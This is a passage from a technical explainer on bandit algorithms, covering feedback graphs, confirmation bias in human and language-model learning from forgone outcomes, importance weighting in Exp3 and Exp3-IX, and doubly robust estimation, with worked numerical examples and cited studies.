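| Weakly observable | Some choice reveals each option, but at least one option fails the condition above | δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
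| Unobservable | No choice reveals at least one of the options | Proportional to T |

δ is the smallest number of options that together reveal every option failing the strong condition. When α and δ both equal 1, regret over a million rounds is on the order of 1,000 in the first class and 10,000 in the second. In the third class, the learner may never find out that the hidden option is the best.

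The police officer's problem is in the first class, and Alon and colleagues prove a regret bound of 5√(T ln K) for it, the same rate as under full information. An officer who stands in a place with probability p sees it with probability 1 − p, so the estimates for a place the officer usually chooses are very noisy. But a sharper inequality for Hedge weights each squared estimate by p(1 − p) instead of p. Each place then contributes p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, and these contributions sum to 1.

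A small change to the graph can move it to a different class. With full information on 100 options, removing the arrows from A to itself and from B to A leaves 98 options that reveal A's outcome. If A and B are the two best options and the rest have much lower rewards, the learner can see A's outcome only by choosing a bad option.

If the learner spends a share γ of its rounds on such choices, those rounds add about γT to its regret. The noise in its estimate of A adds about √(T/γ), which grows as γ shrinks. The two amounts are equal when γ = T^(−1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that means exploring in 1% of them. *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) gives an algorithm that runs faster for this class, but the learner must still explore, since no algorithm can beat the T^(2/3) rate.

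### When the learner never sees the graph

To compute P(j), a learner using ELP has to know which other choices would have revealed j, and often it can't. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2016) gives the example of the shop that learns from each sale about all lower prices. The full set of links depends on the most the buyer would have paid, which the buyer keeps private.

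"Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs" proves that if an adversary chooses both the rewards and the links, a learner that never sees the graph can't improve on the bandit rate of √(KT), even when nearly all the options are linked in every round. In the paper's construction, restated here in terms of rewards, there are 100 options and 10,000 rounds. The best option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5125, and the other 99 do so with probability 0.5. When the best option's reward is 0, choosing any other option reveals it. When its reward is 1, choosing another option reveals it only about 95% of the time. The hidden successes exactly cancel the best option's advantage, so half of its revealed outcomes are successes, as for every other option, and the learner can find its true rate only by choosing it.

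The gain remains if rewards are random and the links do not depend on them. The revealed outcomes are then a fair sample, so the learner can average them without dividing by the probability of seeing them. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm works in phases. In each phase it collects enough outcomes to estimate every remaining option to a given accuracy, drops the options that are clearly worse than the best, and then halves the margin of error. It needs only about α rounds to see each remaining option once, so its regret is of order √(αT), ignoring logarithms, and the learner doesn't need to know α. But if rewards are adversarial and choosing an option may not reveal its own outcome, concealing the graph can make even a two-option problem impossible to learn.

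Links can depend on rewards even without an adversary. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that may decline to answer, such as a doctor who orders more tests instead of making a diagnosis. Each option is a rule for when to answer and what to answer. If the chosen rule answers, the learner sees the correct answer and can score every rule. If it declines, the learner can score only the rules that also decline.

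Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and the doctor has two rules:

| | Young patients | Old patients | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Diagnoses, right 70% of the time | Orders tests, worth 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Rule 2 | Diagnoses, right 60% of the time | Diagnoses, right 90% of the time | 0.75 |

While the doctor uses rule 1, they learn how rule 2 would have done only from young patients. Rule 2's estimate settles at 0.60, below rule 1's 0.65. This estimate for rule 2 is too low because the recorded outcomes, though accurate, leave out the patients it handles best. Rule 2's bonus also keeps shrinking as outcomes arrive, so a doctor who settles on rule 1 stays with it and loses 0.1 per patient, or 1,000 over 10,000 patients. Cortes and colleagues prove that UCB-N can suffer linear regret in this way.

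One remedy is to use only the links that hold for every patient. Rule 2 always reveals rule 1, so that link stays, but the doctor ignores what rule 1 reveals about rule 2. This is safe but wastes a lot of information. Cortes and colleagues' algorithm UCB-GT also keeps a link if, in past data, the chosen rule seldom declined when the other would have answered. When this happens, it records a perfect score for the other rule, so any error makes the learner more likely to try that rule. In tests on ten datasets with 2,000 rules each, UCB-GT used at least five times as many links as the safe version and had lower regret on every dataset.

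### Links that do not exist

People often build a feedback graph by linking options they believe are similar. Oi, Fei and Zhu (2024), in *Graph Feedback Bandits with Similar Arms*, link two options whenever their means differ by less than ε. Unlinked options therefore have means at least ε apart, which keeps α small however many options there are. For example, if all means lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, α is at most 11. Their regret bounds rely on this, but they also assume that choosing a song reveals how the listener would have reacted to every similar song, which does not follow from the songs having similar means. Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, separates graphs in which choosing an option reveals its neighbours' outcomes from graphs in which neighbouring options only have similar means.

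A learner that confuses them may copy the chosen option's reward into its neighbours' records. With the two headlines from earlier, A and B, which have click rates of 50% and 60%, each click or non-click on A would also count for B, and vice versa. The two records would always be identical, so the learner could never find out that B is better, even by showing it. Caron and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in their Flixster experiments, copying the chosen user's response to that user's friends. Its regret was clearly higher than that of UCB-N, which used the friends' actual responses.

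ELP goes wrong in a different way, because a false link changes the probability it divides by. Suppose the learner picks A with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.4, and wrongly believes that C reveals A. It divides A's rewards by 0.5 but sees them in only 10% of rounds, so it estimates a true mean of 0.6 as 0.12 on average. The learner then picks A less often, which lowers the estimate further, so the error grows over more rounds. If the probability of picking A falls to 0.01 and C's stays at 0.4, the estimate falls to about 0.015. A learner that records losses instead of rewards has the opposite problem, because it counts each missing loss as 0, which makes A seem better than it is.

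Wrong links do limited damage if the learner knows how large their errors can be. *Breaking the $T^{3/4}$ Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi, 2026) studies links that convert one option's outcome into an estimate of another's mean, with an error of at most ε. The paper's algorithm averages the converted outcomes and adds ε to every bonus, so that the error does not put any option at a disadvantage. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is of order √(αT) + εT.

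The second term grows in proportion to T, so even a small error eventually outweighs the benefit of the links. With 100 options in ten groups and ε = 0.1, the sum exceeds the ordinary bandit rate of √(KT) after about 4,700 rounds, ignoring constants. With ε = 0.01, this takes about 470,000 rounds. A learner expected to run longer than that should use the links early and then switch to using only the outcomes it has observed.

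## Uneven learning from forgone outcomes in people and language models

A learner that sees every outcome can still end up with wrong estimates if it learns more from some outcomes than others. People seem to learn more from outcomes that support the choice they just made, and at least one early language model did the same.

### Four learning rates

Psychologists describe this with an update that has four learning rates instead of one. After each choice, the learner computes one prediction error for the option it chose and another for the option it passed over. The rate it applies depends on the option and on whether the outcome beat the estimate:

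| | Better than expected | Worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen option | αc⁺ | αc⁻ |
| Unchosen option | αu⁺ | αu⁻ |

Each estimate then moves by its rate times its prediction error. Confirmation bias is the pattern in which αc⁺ and αu⁻ are high and the other two are low. A learner with this bias updates quickly when the chosen option does better than expected or the unchosen option does worse, and slowly in the opposite cases.

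Suppose the site in the headline example can see how each visitor would have reacted to either headline. Both estimates start at 0.5, the high learning rate is 0.3, the low rate is 0.1, and the site shows A. If A gets a click and B would not have, Q(A) rises to 0.65 and Q(B) falls to 0.35. If A gets no click and B would have, Q(A) falls to 0.45 and Q(B) rises to 0.55. The two visitors provide equally strong evidence, but the estimates end up 0.3 apart after the first and 0.1 apart after the second.

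More data does not remove the distortion. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the learner uses rate a⁺ after a 1 and a⁻ after a 0. Its estimate Q rises by a⁺(1 − Q) with probability p and falls by a⁻Q with probability 1 − p. These movements balance at

Q = p·a⁺ / (p·a⁺ + (1 − p)·a⁻),

which equals p only if the two rates are equal. The estimates for the headlines hover around these values:

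| | Estimate of A | Estimate of B |
|---|---|---|
| True click rate | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Site keeps showing A | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Site keeps showing B | 0.25 | 0.82 |

When a site keeps showing option A, its value estimate for A is more than twice its estimate for option B, even though it has data on every click that B would have earned.

### What people do with forgone outcomes

People learn from the outcomes of options they pass over. In *Counterfactual Choice and Learning in a Neural Network*, Boorman, Behrens and Rushworth (2011) had people choose repeatedly among a face, a house and a body. The screen showed how many points each picture was worth in that round, but the chance of earning those points changed over time, and people had to estimate it from past outcomes. They also saw the outcomes of the two pictures they had passed over. In two thirds of the rounds, they chose between those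 two pictures before seeing their outcomes.

The researchers fitted two Bayesian learners to these choices, one that used forgone outcomes and one that ignored them. The learner that used forgone outcomes had the better Bayesian information criterion (BIC), 4,175.6 against 4,547.1. BIC penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. In a further model with separate learning rates for chosen and unchosen options, the two rates did not differ.

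People can learn at the same average rate from chosen and unchosen options and still show confirmation bias, if they learn more when the chosen option does better than expected and when the unchosen option does worse. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) tested for this pattern in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, using two experiments with 20 people each. Each person made 192 choices between paired symbols that won or lost a point, with 24 rounds per pair. In some pairs both symbols won half the time, and in others one won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In a third kind, the chances were 83% and 17% and switched places after 12 rounds.

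In the first experiment people saw only the outcome of their own choice, and they learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. That could reflect a taste for good news in general or for news that supports the choice. The second experiment also showed the forgone outcome, which separates the two explanations: a general taste for good news would raise αu⁺, while a taste for support would raise αu⁻. People learned more from bad news about the unchosen symbol, and the interaction was very strong (F = 119.2). The average BIC scores point the same way:

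| What the model allows | BIC |
|---|---|
| One rate for supporting outcomes, one for contradicting outcomes | 155.0 |
| All four rates | 162.0 |
| Confirmation ignored, but a tendency to repeat the last choice | 165.2 |
| One rate for the chosen option, one for the unchosen | 178.2 |
| A single rate | 179.1 |
| One rate for good surprises, one for bad | 180.7 |

People with a stronger bias did as well as the others while the chances stayed fixed, but they chose the better symbol less often after the switch. The correlation between bias and correct choices after the switch was −0.66 in the first experiment and −0.47 in the second. People with a stronger bias also developed firmer preferences between equally good symbols. Even so, people who saw forgone outcomes chose correctly more often overall than people who did not.

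### Habit and other explanations

Someone who tends to repeat past choices regardless of their outcomes behaves much like someone who gives less weight to bad news about those choices. The repetition model in the table covers only a simple version of this tendency, whereas a habit can build up gradually over many rounds.

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, used data from ten published experiments to check how well the usual methods separate confirmation bias from a habit of repeating choices. They fitted each person's choices with a learner that had a gradual habit but no confirmation bias, simulated new choices from the fitted learners, and analysed those choices with a standard model that allows both. The analysis should have found no bias, but it found one in nearly every experiment. One reason is that the standard fitting method pulls the habit term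 towards zero, so the model accounts for the leftover repetition with biased learning.

When they tested the real data against this artificial bias, several published results no longer stood out from it, but others still did, and the evidence pooled across studies still favoured a genuine bias. The pattern is therefore probably real but smaller than the early fits suggest.

Agrawal and Shenoy (2021), in *Tracking what matters*, propose that people track a single number between −1 and 1, for how sure they are that one option is better than the other, instead of keeping two value estimates. When the two outcomes differ, the number moves towards the option that paid more. When they are equal, it moves towards the option the person just chose. On three full-feedback datasets with 56 people, this model fitted better than the two-rate confirmation model, with the same number of parameters. The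 margins were small (misfit of 68.8 against 69.6 in one dataset), but the advantage held for almost everyone. The two models' predictions differ mainly in rounds with equal outcomes, which made up 37.5% of the rounds in the 75/25 pairs.

### Knowing which option is better but not what it is worth

If people mostly use a forgone outcome to judge which option did better, they may learn little about how much either option is worth. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pairs of symbols that paid either €1 or 10 cents. In each pair, one symbol paid 75% of the time and the other 25%. Other pairs involved losses. Afterwards, people chose between symbols from different pairs, without feedback.

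The better symbol of a 10-cent pair is worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol of a €1 pair is worth 25 cents. Yet people chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71% of the comparisons in which it appeared and the 25-cent symbol in only 41%. They seem to have remembered whether each symbol was the better or worse one in its pair.

People who saw forgone outcomes tended to learn more in relative terms. Bavard and colleagues fitted a weight that is 0 if a person learns absolute amounts and 1 if they learn only how an outcome compares with others in the same pair. The weight averaged 0.29 among 20 people who saw only the outcomes of their own choices, and 0.52 among 40 people who also saw forgone outcomes in half the rounds. People with a higher weight chose better within the 10-cent pairs, where the differences are small, but worse once the symbols were put into new pairs.

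Language models have shown a similar effect. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) fitted the same kind of weight to four models. The weight was 0.13 with an ordinary prompt and 0.26 when the prompt presented the outcomes side by side. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that relative value bias shrank greatly in GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B when the instructions told them to think about expected outcomes.

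### Language models with full feedback

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) applies the four-rate analysis to Claude v1.3, a 2023 language model from Anthropic. The model chose between two slot machines 40 times per block, with all past results listed in its prompt. In half the blocks, the list also included what the other machine would have paid. By the end of a block, regret per choice was 0.07 without forgone outcomes and 0.02 with them, similar to people's results on the same task.

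Like people, the language model learned more from good news about its chosen machine and from bad news about the other one. The two-rate confirmation model also fitted better than the four-rate one. In a separate task, some rounds described another player's choices ("someone else played Machine H"), and the bias disappeared for those rounds, as it does in people. However, the fits had no term for habit, so the problem that Vidal-Perez and colleagues found may also have inflated this bias.

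Tests from 2026 cover newer models but address different questions. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek two equally good options and showed them only the outcome of the option they chose. The models almost always started with the same option, and early wins led them to keep choosing it, while people split their choices evenly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), by contrast, found that reasoning models searching laboratory datasets for the best candidates all overreacted to new data, and none clung to its initial beliefs. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studied confirmation bias in another sense, the habit of proposing tests that fit one's current guess, and found less of it in recent models that reason for longer.

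None of these three experiments showed models the outcomes of options they did not choose, so the experiments do not settle whether current models weight such outcomes unevenly. The Claude v1.3 result is weak evidence about current models.

### Rare events and opposite payoffs

Even with full feedback, a learner can also go wrong by relying on too few rounds. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that when language models had full information, their regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but that GPT-4's did not in some simple cases.

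*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compares GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people on four tasks. Each person or model made 100 choices between A and B and saw both payoffs every time. The models received their history either as a running chat or as a complete record in each prompt, making four model groups.

| Option A | Option B | Better on average | People choosing B | Model groups choosing B |
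|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | A, by 0.1 | 71% | 74–90% |
| Always 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | B, by 0.1 | 28% | 14–49% |
| 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, paying in the same rounds as A | B, by 1 | 91% | 59–96% |
| 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, paying only when A does not | B, by 1.5 | 65% | 50–61% |

In the first two tasks, people and models mostly chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it is. Small samples explain much of this. In the first task, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five rounds in a row contain no loss of 10, which makes B look better than A. Even a learner that correctly averaged all 100 rounds would prefer B 45% of the time, because B's payoffs vary so much that the gap of 0.1 between the options' expected payoffs takes on the order of 1,000 rounds to detect. Choices in these two tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone reasoned badly.

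Confirmation bias would make the problem worse and permanent. In the second task, a learner that keeps choosing A updates its estimate of B at the low rate after each +10 and at the high rate after each −1. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, that estimate hovers around −0.61 instead of +0.1.

The fourth task is a better test. After 100 rounds, B has the higher plain average 97% of the time, yet people chose it in only 65% of rounds and most model groups in about half. B pays more than A in exactly half the rounds, so a learner that follows the latest result would not settle on it. The models mostly followed the latest result. On average across the tasks, 78% to 91% of their choices matched the option that had just paid more, compared with 67% of people's choices. Giving the models the complete record in every prompt helped somewhat, but three of the four groups still did little better than chance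 on the fourth task.

People's errors had a different source. In the first task, people who had just chosen A were more likely to switch to B after seeing it lose 10 than after seeing it gain 1 (58% against 48%). None of the models did this. People's sensitivity to a rare outcome also fell to its lowest point three rounds after the event and then rose again, while the models reacted strongly in the next round and hardly at all after that. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this wave, and the underweighting of rare events, to people searching for patterns in the sequence.

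### When the bias can raise earnings

Confirmation bias distorts the estimates, but it can still help a learner that chooses erratically. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated learners that see both outcomes, using every combination of the two learning rates from 0.05 to 0.95. Many of the learners chose probabilistically, picking the option with the lower estimate more often when the two estimates were closer. A "temperature" setting controlled how random the choices were.

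At a temperature of zero, where the learner always picks the option with the higher estimate, the plain-average learner earned about 0.2% more than the best biased learner. At temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the best biased learner earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more than the plain-average learner.

The bias can help because it pushes the two estimates apart, as the headline example shows. With accurate estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 and a temperature of 0.1, the site shows B to only 73% of visitors. If its biased estimates have settled at 0.25 and 0.82, it shows B to more than 99%. If they have settled in the wrong order, at 0.75 and 0.33, it shows B to fewer than 2%. The bias therefore helps here only if the learner spends more than about 73% of its time settled on the better option.

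It often will, because the worse option is easier to leave. A learner that picks the higher of these settled estimates drops A after four visitors in a row who would have clicked on B but not A, but it drops B only after five in a row who would have clicked on A but not B. If a visitor's reactions to the two headlines are independent, 30% of visitors are of the first kind and 20% of the second, so a run long enough to make the learner drop A is about 25 times as likely as one long enough to make it drop B.

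The gain depends on several conditions:

- The choices must be noisy, but not so noisy that the estimates hardly matter.
- The sequence must be long enough. The advantage was missing in the very shortest runs and kept growing up to 1,024 rounds.
- The learner must see both outcomes. If it sees only its own, the reward probabilities determine whether it should learn more from good surprises or from bad ones.

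It is less clear how stable the rewards must be for the bias to help. In the simulations, it still helped when the reward probabilities switched or drifted. But *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* notes that the advantage shrinks in changing environments, and in the experiments of Palminteri and colleagues, more biased people did worse after a switch. Lefebvre and colleagues searched for the learning rates that earned the most in each environment, whereas people showed much the same bias whether or not the probabilities were going to switch.

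Two other results support the idea that the bias can be useful. Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch to earn as much as possible on two-option tasks, and fits to the networks' choices showed the same uneven learning rates. A moderate bias also improves the choices of groups of simulated learners, according to *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*.

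None of this justifies building the bias into an algorithm that can simply pick the option with the highest estimate, since it has no noise to guard against. The distorted estimates also lead it to worse choices when the options change. Suppose the site has settled on B, with an estimate of 0.82, and adds a third headline with a true click rate of 0.7. As an unchosen option, the new headline settles at about 0.44, so the site keeps showing B until a long run of visitors who favor the new headline reverses the ranking.

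## Weighting observed rewards by the chance of being chosen

A learner that sees one reward per round can still give every option an estimate that is right on average in every round. It does this by importance weighting, the reweighting from the first section, in which it divides an observed reward by the probability of the pick that produced it. (ELP, the algorithm for feedback graphs, divides by the probability of seeing an outcome instead.)

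A plain average of the observed rewards can be too high if the learner picks an option more often when its expected reward is higher. Suppose headline B gets clicks from 80% of morning visitors and 40% of evening visitors, with equal numbers of each, so its mean is 0.6. If the site shows B to half of the morning visitors but only a tenth of the evening ones, five in six of the people who see B are morning visitors, and the plain average approaches 0.73. With importance weighting, a morning click counts as 1/0.5 = 2, an evening click counts as 1/0.1 = 10, and visitors who aren't shown B count as 0. The average over all visitors is then 0.6.

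To see why this works, take one option in one round. Let r be the reward it would give and p the probability that the learner picks it. The learner enters r/p if it picks the option and 0 if it doesn't, so the average entry is

p · (r/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = r.

Only the learner's choice has to be random for the estimate to be right on average, so the rewards can be any numbers, even ones an opponent sets.

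### What the unchosen options receive

The 0 is an arbitrary choice. If the learner works with losses (1 minus the reward), it enters loss/p for the chosen option and a loss of 0 for the others. Translated back into rewards, the entries are

- 1 − (1 − r)/p for the chosen option
- 1 for every other option.

So every unchosen option gets the highest possible reward, 1, in every round. At the end of the first section, recording a 1 for an unseen option was a mistake. Here, the option's entries in the rounds when it is chosen make up for those 1s on average. For example, if an option always gives 0 and is chosen with probability p = 0.1, its entry is −9 when chosen and 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

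The learner can choose these fixed numbers freely, but any estimate that uses only the learner's pick and the observed reward, and that is right on average whatever the rewards are, must divide that reward by p.

### One round of Exp3

Exp3 feeds these entries to Hedge. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and options A, B and C have current probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The learner picks C and gets a reward of 0, which is a loss of 1.

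| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the round | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Loss entry | 0 | 0 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Factor applied to the weight, exp(−η · entry) | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Probability after the round | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The reward entries would be 1, 1 and −9, and they lead to the same probabilities, because adding 1 to every option's total multiplies all the weights by the same factor. If C had given a reward of 1, its loss would have been 0 and the probabilities would have stayed the same.

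Dividing raw rewards instead of losses makes the choice probabilities swing more. A reward of 1 from C counts as 10, which raises C's probability from 0.10 to 0.23 and lowers A's from 0.60 to 0.51. Both versions are unbiased, but with raw rewards, a lucky reward from a rarely chosen option lowers the probability of every other option.

### Rare choices and noisy estimates

If an option has loss y and is chosen with probability p, the variance of its weighted estimate is y²(1 − p)/p. For a loss of 1, the variance is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.1 and 99 at p = 0.01. As Exp3 learns to avoid an option, its estimate of that option's loss becomes noisier.

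A single large loss estimate can ruin a run of Exp3. Suppose there are two options and 10,000 rounds. A has a loss of 0 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 1 in each of the rest. B has a loss of 0.5 per round in the first half and 0 in the second, so B is the better single option, with a total loss of 2,500 against A's 5,000. Exp3 favours A early on. If B's probability has fallen to 0.0001 when the learner happens to pick it in the first half, that pick adds 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000 to B's estimated loss. In the second half, A's estimated loss rises by about 1 per round, too slowly to catch up with B's before the run ends. The learner therefore keeps picking A, loses about 5,000, and ends with a regret of about 2,500, a quarter of the number of rounds.

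For long enough runs, there are problems of this kind on which Exp3's regret is at least T/4 with probability above 1/131. In most runs, though, the learner never makes the unlucky pick, so B's estimated loss stays too low, and the learner switches to B soon enough to lose less than it would have by always choosing either option. Exp3's average regret stays low only because the negative regret in these runs cancels the large regret in the bad ones.

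The older remedy was to force exploration. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) describes Exp3.P, an algorithm that mixes uniformly random picks into its choices and adds a bonus proportional to 1/p to every option's reward estimate, chosen or not. Researchers widely believed that a learner needed on the order of √(KT) random picks to be safe in nearly every run. With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1,000 random picks, some of them on options the learner already knows are bad.

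Implicit exploration changes the estimate and leaves the choices alone. *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (2026), which dates from 2014, introduced it for feedback graphs, and Neu applied it to ordinary bandits. The algorithm, Exp3-IX, is Exp3 with one change. The loss entry for the chosen option is

loss / (p + γ),

where γ is a small positive number, and the entry for the others is still 0. No entry can now exceed 1/γ.

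For two options and 10,000 rounds, Neu's recommended γ is about 0.0042. B's entry after the unlucky pick is then 0.5/0.0043, or about 117, instead of 5,000, and A's losses in the second half offset it in about 117 rounds. The variance of B's entry falls from about 2,500 to 1.4. But γ also biases the entries downward, to an average of p/(p + γ) times the true loss. That is 99% of the true loss at p = 0.5 but only about 2% at p = 0.0001.

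That looks like a poor estimate of B, but the error always makes rarely chosen options look better than they are, so the learner goes back to them sooner. Valko describes the method as "merely pretending to explore". Neu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no option's estimated total loss exceeds its true total by more than ln(K/δ)/(2γ). In the example, with δ = 0.05, this bound is 443.

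The resulting guarantee covers single runs and not just the average over runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Exp3-IX is at most

2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT / ln K) + 1) · ln(2/δ).

With two options, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this gives 1,611, so a regret of 2,500 like the one above can happen in at most 1% of runs, for any sequence of rewards.

### Adding a prediction

Entering 0 for an unchosen option is a poor guess if the option usually pays 0.7. The learner can enter a prediction m instead, and use importance weighting only to correct it:

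- m + (r − m)/p for the chosen option
- m for every other option.

The doubly robust estimate gives every option a predicted reward m, then adds (r − m)/p to the chosen option, where r is its observed reward and p is the probability of choosing it. An option's average estimate is m + p · (r − m)/p = r, so the prediction cancels out and the estimate is unbiased however wrong m is. Setting m = 0 gives plain importance weighting, and m = 1 gives the loss version.

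Suppose the learner picks an option with probability 0.1, the option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the predicted reward is 0.6. The estimate for a round is 0.6 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.6 if the learner picks the option and it succeeds, 0.6 − 0.6/0.1 = −5.4 if the learner picks it and it fails, and 0.6 if the learner picks something else. The average estimate is 0.1 × (0.7 × 4.6 − 0.3 × 5.4) + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.7, which equals the option's true average reward.

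The gain is in the variance. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derive a formula for it, which for a single option with mean μ and reward variance σ² comes to

σ²/p + ((1 − p)/p) · (μ − m)².

The first term is the noise in the rewards, magnified by the division. The second comes from the randomness of the learner's choice, and it shrinks as the prediction gets closer to the mean. With p = 0.1:

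| Mean reward | Prediction | Variance of one entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 (plain importance weighting) | 6.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.10 |
| 0.2 | 0 (plain importance weighting) | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 6.01 |

Over 1,000 rounds, using a prediction reduces the typical error in the estimate of the 0.7 option from 0.081 to 0.047. Even a perfect prediction can't bring the variance per round below 2.10. At that variance, the typical error is the same as for a simple average of the 100 or so rewards the learner sees from this option.

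The prediction in the last row gives a higher variance than entering 0 would. This happens whenever a prediction is more than twice the mean, because it is then further from the mean than 0 is. The estimate is still unbiased, but it needs about three times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

Doubly robust estimation is useful when the learner is unsure of its own probabilities. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias is the product of the error in the prediction and the relative error in the probability, so the bias is zero if either the prediction or the probability is exactly right. Suppose an option's true value is 0.7 and its predicted value is 0.60, while its true probability of being chosen is 0.1 but is recorded as 0.125. Importance weighting alone gives an average estimate of 0.56, and the doubly robust estimate averages 0.68.

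They tested the method on nine labelled datasets with between 4 and 26 classes. To imitate bandit feedback, they revealed for each example only whether one randomly chosen label was correct, then estimated how often a given classifier would be wrong. Over 500 repetitions, the estimate that relied on predictions alone was heavily biased because its linear model fitted the data badly. The doubly robust estimate used the same model but was unbiased, and its overall error was lower than that of importance weighting. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) is a later version of this work with experiments on benchmark data and two large real-world problems. It concludes that the method "virtually always improves" on importance weighting.

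If the model was fitted to the same reward that is used to correct its prediction, the difference r − m is too small and part of the correction disappears. For a fixed dataset, Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, recommend splitting the data in half, fitting the model on one half and applying the estimate to the other, then swapping the halves. A bandit learner can instead use a model fitted to earlier rounds. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that the estimate then stays unbiased even though the learner's probabilities keep changing in response to past rewards.

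### Doubly robust Thompson sampling

In many problems the learner knows something about each option before choosing, such as an article's topic and the reader's history. Kim, Kim and Paik (2021), in *Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling with Linear Payoffs*, study the case where each option comes with a list of d numbers, called its context, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The coefficients are unknown and the same for all options.

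Ordinary linear Thompson sampling estimates the coefficients by regression on the options it chose. It throws away the contexts of the others, since it has no rewards to go with them. The doubly robust version fills the gaps:

1. For each option, the learner draws a set of coefficients from its current distribution and uses them to score the option. The option with the highest score is the candidate.
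2. It computes the probability that this candidate would come out on top. If the probability is not above a threshold just below 1/N, where N is the number of options, it draws again, up to a set number of times.
3. It picks the candidate, sees the reward, and computes a doubly robust estimate for every option, with predictions from a regression on earlier rounds.
4. It refits the coefficients on the contexts and estimates of all N options.

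Step 2 ensures that the learner rarely divides by a very small probability. With 20 options, it almost never divides by less than 1/21. Rounding small probabilities up to the threshold instead would bias the estimates.

With redrawing, however, an option below the threshold is almost never chosen, so its entries are almost always the model's predictions without a correction. This does little harm if the linear relation holds, since rewards from the other options also help determine the coefficients. But if the relation is wrong for that option, the learner is very unlikely to detect the error from its rewards.

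Kim and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T/φ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where φ² measures how much the contexts vary in the direction in which they vary least. In favourable cases, such as contexts spread evenly over a ball, 1/φ² is about d, the number of features, which makes the bound d√T. The standard bound for linear Thompson sampling is d^(3/2)·√T, which is about 5.5 times larger with 30 features, ignoring constants. The proof requires contexts to be independent from round to round and to vary in every direction.

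In simulations with 10 or 20 options, 20 or 30 features and 20,000 rounds, the new algorithm had lower regret than linear Thompson sampling and than a version that importance-weights only the chosen contexts. The difference was clearest in the early rounds, when the other two algorithms' coefficient errors grew rapidly and the new algorithm's did not. The advantage was larger with more features. However, each result averages only ten runs, and because the rewards came from an exactly linear model, the simulations provide little evidence about problems where the linear assumption fails.

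Kim and colleagues see the main benefit of doubly robust estimation as the use of all the contexts, rather than protection against a bad model. A bandit learner knows its choice probabilities because it sets them, so plain importance weighting is also unbiased.

### Random choices with known, positive probabilities

The correction needs a positive probability for every option whose value the learner wants to estimate. Suppose the site never shows headline B to phone users, who are 30% of its visitors, and B's click rate is 0.6 among everyone else. Plain importance weighting assigns 0 to every phone user and estimates B at 0.42. The loss version assigns them 1 and estimates B at 0.72. The two agree on average when the probabilities are positive, but here they differ because they assign different values to phone users, and B's true mean could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.72. Agarwal and Kakade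 note that, in general, no method can avoid an error proportional to the share of visitors who never see the option.

The learner also has to know the probability of choosing each option. Exp3 computes these probabilities before it picks. Thompson sampling draws random values for the options and picks the highest, and the probability that a given option has the highest value is hard to compute. Kim and colleagues draw a separate set of coefficients for each option, which lets them approximate this probability with a formula.

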